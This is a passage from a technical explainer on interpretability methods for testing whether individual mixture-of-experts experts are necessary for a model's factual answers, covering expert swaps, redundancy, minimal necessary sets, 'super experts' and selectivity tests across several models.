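The model may lose the answer with at least one replacement expert, with most of them, or with all of them. A Mixtral layer leaves six experts unselected for each token, so showing these outcomes requires at least one, four and six swaps that lose the answer, respectively. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B leaves 120 unselected, so the numbers are 1, 61 and 120.

A changed answer after a single swap is weak evidence that the tested expert was necessary, because the replacement may have caused the change. The test is most informative when the replacement is the runner-up, the expert the router would normally choose if the tested expert were unavailable.

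A few runs can show that most replacements fail. If half of the 120 replacements preserved the answer, five drawn at random would all lose it only 2.9 per cent of the time. Five failures out of five are therefore good evidence that most replacements fail, but poor evidence that all of them do. Even if 20 random replacements all lost the answer, as many as 15 of the 120 could still preserve it, since that result would then occur just over 5 per cent of the time. Establishing that every replacement fails requires testing all 120, although testing can stop as soon as one preserves the answer, because that refutes the claim.

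Even then, the researcher has only tried one replacement for the expert. The strictest claim of necessity is that the model can't produce the answer with any set of experts in that layer that excludes the tested one. In Mixtral, 21 of the 28 possible pairs exclude it, so a researcher can test this claim by trying them all, at least for stated gate weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1.3 trillion sets of eight exclude it, which is too many to try.

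### Why an unchanged answer doesn't show that the expert was unused

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies an old puzzle about causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so removing one at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller argues that removing one component at a time from a network misses redundant causes for the same reason. For example, two neurons might each raise the activity of a third almost to its ceiling, so that removing either one changes little.

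The same could happen with two experts, A and B. In the first case below, each supplies 3 units of evidence for "Ottawa", but a later component adds at most 3 units to the logit difference. In the second case, there is no such limit, and each expert adds 1.5 units. In both cases, the rest of the model contributes −1 and the replacement experts contribute nothing.

| | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
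|---|---|---|
| Untouched run | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| A replaced | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| B replaced | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| A and B replaced | −1.0 | −1.0 |

"Ottawa" still has a higher logit than the foil after every single swap, but a lower one after every joint swap. Each single swap changes the logit difference, which shows that each expert contributed, unless a ceiling keeps the difference constant.

Mueller thinks that causes in neural networks usually add up, as in the second column, so each can be detected. When he wrote, no one had confirmed a case in a large language model where several active components were each enough to produce the same effect.

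Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such cases in GPT-2 small, a dense model. They compared damaging with restoring, as described earlier, and classed connections that only restoration revealed as OR gates, where one input is enough. Removing one of these connections had little effect on the output, which partly follows from how they identified the gates. But the inputs to an OR gate also came almost exclusively from components with the same function, which is independent evidence of redundancy. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something, so the result doesn't show how common redundancy is in factual recall.

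In another version of the puzzle, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller calls this preemption and notes that researchers have found it in language models, where some components take over only after others fail.

Routing creates the same situation by design, because the runner-up doesn't run as long as the router picks the tested expert. If suppressing the tested expert brings in the runner-up and the model still answers "Ottawa", the runner-up is an adequate backup, but the tested expert may well have supplied the answer in the untouched run. Removing the expert without replacing it helps because no backup enters that layer, though later layers may still compensate for the loss.

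Tian and colleagues found that later-ranked experts can still be useful when experts overlap, so overlap does not prove that experts are redundant. Testing for redundancy requires swapping the overlapping experts together.

### Finding a minimal necessary set

When two experts back each other up, the useful result is a set. Let $M$ be some of the experts that ran, and let $\Delta(M)$ be the logit difference after replacing exactly those. $M$ is a minimal necessary set if

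$$\Delta(M) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(M') > 0 \ \text{ for every smaller set } M' \subsetneq M .$$

The model then switches from the answer to the foil when all of the set's members are replaced, and keeps the answer when at least one of them stays. In the table above, A and B form such a set in both columns. An answer can have several such sets. If it requires C and at least one of A and B, then C alone is a minimal necessary set, and so is the pair of A and B.

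Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight experts per layer, which form 255 sets, so testing every set at one layer and position is feasible. But the 384 experts active at one position across all layers form 73,536 pairs and more than nine million sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise.

Such a search can start from any set of experts whose replacement makes the model lose the correct answer, such as the groups of up to 25 that Bandarkar and colleagues found for single questions. The researcher restores the original experts one at a time. If the answer stays wrong, the restored expert can stay. If the correct answer returns, that expert belongs to the set, and the researcher replaces it again before testing the next. One pass takes at most 25 runs, but testing the experts in a different order can produce a different set.

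The set of experts found may also be larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies the related problem of finding the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour. In one example, dropping any single component from a set of three breaks the network, but dropping two together does not, because those two cancel each other out. Experts that favour the foil could cause a similar problem in forced routing, since replacing one of them can bring a lost answer back. If replacing more experts never brings the answer back, one pass through the set is enough. Otherwise the researcher has to test every smaller set, which takes 14 further runs for a set of four.

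A factual answer may also depend on a set of neurons rather than a whole expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removing a set of neurons nearly eliminated programming ability. If the neurons that matter for a fact are spread over many experts, swapping one expert removes only a few of them.

### How a changed answer can mislead

The replacement expert may have caused the error, as in the earlier four-expert example. Besides trying several replacements, the researcher can, as a control, remove the original expert without replacing it. If the model still answers "Ottawa" after this removal but not with a particular replacement, that replacement is more likely to have caused the error than the absence of the original expert.

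Some swaps also change the residual stream much more than others, and a large enough change in almost any direction could change the answer. A control experiment can swap other experts that ran at the same place, scale each resulting change to the same length, and check whether the answer stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied a similar correction to their measure of specificity, which removed much of the leading expert's advantage.

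When two answers are nearly tied, any swap looks important, so the earlier checks require a minimum lead and repeated runs. The researcher can also check whether the tested expert's effect stands out from the effects of the other active experts in the layer (seven in Qwen3-30B-A3B) on the same fact.

The result should also hold when the prompt is reworded. If an expert is necessary for "The capital of Canada is the city of" but not for "Canada's capital is the city of", its effect may depend on the phrasing. However, the router may not select the expert for the second prompt. Suppressing it would then change nothing, but that wouldn't show that the expert is unimportant when it runs. Engmann and colleagues used this to check their code, requiring that removing an expert have a larger effect at a position where it runs than at one where it doesn't.

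Searching many experts can produce false positives even within a single layer. Finding which of the eight active experts harms the answer most when replaced proves little, because one of them always ranks first. If all eight were equally important, an expert named in advance would still rank first on one fact in eight. The chance that it ranks first on three unrelated facts is 1 in 512. Three wordings of one fact are weaker evidence, because they are not independent. If each of the eight experts is tested separately for statistical significance, the simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, giving 0.00625.

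### Experts that the model needs for any text

An expert can pass all of these checks and still have no special connection with Canada. The clearest examples are the "super experts" described in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3 (numbers 68, 92 and 82, respectively). Mixtral has one, expert 3 in layer 1.

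These experts matter because of what they do at the first token of a text. The router gives them very high scores there, and their outputs contain a few extremely large values. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest values from the three experts are 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeds 64. These values stay in the residual stream through nearly all later layers and make the first token an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention from every later token. Removing the three experts reduced the attention the first token receives by about 90 per cent.

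| Removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of nine tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2 | 77.8 | 89.6 |
| Three super experts | 55.0 | 56.0 | 42.4 |
| Three random experts | 70.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 |
| Three random experts from the same layers | 70.2 | 77.8 | 89.6 |

In the model's reasoning mode, removing the super experts lowered the score on a harder mathematics test from 88.0 to 1.4 per cent. In Mixtral, removing a single expert lowered the average score on the nine tests from 67.8 to 49.4. The random experts are a lenient comparison because most of them probably don't run at the first token, so it would be fairer to remove other experts that do. Still, the collapse of the attention sink provides a specific explanation for the damage.

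A swap at the final "of" leaves the first token unchanged, so it should not disturb the attention sink, even in layers 1 to 3. Overriding the router at every position would disturb it, and a swap at the subject might too if the prompt begins with the subject, as in "Canada has its capital in the city of". The risk may also depend on the model. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS has a learned term in its attention step that absorbs surplus attention, so it may rely less on the experts that affect the sink.

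Testing the same expert on other facts can reveal this kind of general damage. If replacing it also makes the model get the capital of Japan, the author of *Hamlet* and the boiling point of water wrong, the expert is necessary for much more than "Ottawa". Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text is a quicker first check.

### A pre-registered test of selectivity

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026) tested Command A+ and found that whether damage counts as specific can depend on how it is measured. The model has 218 billion parameters and runs 8 of 128 routed experts per layer. Before switching any experts off, the researchers used the routing records to pick 16 experts each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

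They then barred each group from being chosen, let the router pick others, and recalculated the gate weights. A group passed if barring it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than the mean rise for about ten random groups plus two standard deviations, and raised the loss on any related text, such as another language, by at most a third as much. A stricter version applied both conditions to the unfavourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The losses in the table are in nats.

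| Group | Rise on its own text (95% interval) | Limit set by random groups | Largest rise on related text | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 | pass | fail |
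| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Five of the six groups did more damage to their own text than random groups did, so they mattered for that text. Only the Arabic group was also selective under the strict rule. Spanish passed the simple rule by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold would have changed how many groups passed.

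The conclusions also depended on the text and the measure. The Spanish group looked selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed Arabic. Removing the mathematics group barely affected general reasoning as measured by the probability of correct solutions, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems. Removing the code group left accuracy on 60 programming tasks unchanged but raised the loss on the text of the problems by 1.29 nats.

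The main result held when the researchers replaced the compressed model with the full-precision one. Again, only Arabic passed, with a rise of 1.81 nats, and Spanish now narrowly failed the simple rule too. As a positive control, they applied their analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same separation. This control is less convincing because the figures they report describe overlap in routing, so they don't show that the removal test can detect a specialised group.

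The groups may also contain many more experts than the number of labels suggests, because the paper identifies experts by number alone and switches off the experts with those numbers in every layer. With 32 layers, 16 numbers would cover 512 experts. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in another, so grouping them could hide specialisation within single layers.

None of the six groups concerns a particular fact, but a researcher could use the same design for one by choosing the expert, the replacements, the measure and the threshold in advance. Replacing the expert would then have to harm the model's answer about the chosen fact more than replacing other active experts does, and harm its answers about unrelated facts much less. The limit of one third is arbitrary, so reporting both effects is better than reporting only whether the expert passed.

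### What was the expert necessary for?

An expert that passes every control may still not store the fact. When the model is asked for the capital of Canada, the expert might instead help it recognise Canada, prepare it to name a city, or raise the logit of "Ottawa" after earlier layers have retrieved the answer.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026) suggests that many experts have narrow functions of this sort. For each expert, the researchers collected the 20 texts in which it changed the residual stream most, measured by gate weight times the length of its output vector. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these texts. The same model then used the label to judge whether the expert had been active in each of 20 further texts, half of them positive examples. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when every judgement is right.

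The labels describe tasks more than subjects. In OLMoE, one expert in layer 1 continues chemical names after fragments such as "amine", one in layer 4 processes patent and legal language, and one in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 12 responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts and promotes place names. Lu and colleagues found an expert in the same layer that helps with many facts about places. An expert like these could be necessary for an answer about an Iranian district, but we can't tell from its label whether it supplies the district's province or only helps continue such entries in their usual form.

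To test the labels, the researchers picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 sentences for each expert. Each sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the target word, or among the top eight. In 80 per cent of cases it did not run on sentences written for other experts.

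An expert can reach the top eight easily because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit at all will be among them. The researchers measured each expert's direct contribution without removing or replacing any expert, though they call the result causal. The test supports the labels as descriptions of when experts run and which words they promote, but it doesn't show that the model needs those experts. The researchers recommend checking labels by ablation.

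If forcing a different expert makes the model stop answering "Ottawa", making the same swap on related prompts can narrow down what the replaced expert does.

| Prompt on which the model also fails | What the expert may help with |
|---|---|
| "Canada lies on the continent of" | recognising Canada |
| "The capital of Japan is the city of" | answering questions about capitals |
| "The Rideau Canal runs from Kingston to" | producing the word "Ottawa" |
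| "The Statue of Liberty stands in the city of" | naming a city after these words |

The comparison is informative only if the expert runs at the tested position in each prompt. Several prompts of each kind are also better than one, since an expert may help with some capitals and not others. If the model fails only on wordings of the original question, the expert is necessary for something specific to that fact. The expert could still be just one step in retrieving the fact, with the information stored elsewhere.

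### The strongest claim for each result

The claims below assume that the model scored the right answer well above the alternatives, that repeated runs agreed, and that the researchers state the gate weights and how they handled later layers.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The answer and the logit difference survive replacement | The model can do without the expert here, though it may have used it |
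| The answer survives, but the logit difference falls more than it does when other active experts are replaced | The expert supports the answer but is not necessary for it |
| Restoring the expert's output rescues the answer in a damaged run, but replacing the expert in an intact run does not lose it | The output is sufficient in that damaged run, and the expert is not necessary |
| Each single swap preserves the answer, but the joint swap loses it | The experts are necessary as a set, provided other sets of the same size do less damage |
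| One replacement loses the answer, but most preserve it | The answer is sensitive to that replacement |
| Most replacements lose the answer, and replacing other active experts does not | The expert is hard to replace for this prompt |
| Every unselected expert in the layer loses the answer | No other single expert in the layer can take its place under the tested conditions |
| Unrelated facts fail as well | The expert is necessary for general processing |
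| Other facts about the subject fail, but unrelated facts survive | The expert is necessary for handling the subject |
| Only this fact fails, in several wordings and with most replacements | The expert is necessary for recalling this fact, but need not store it |
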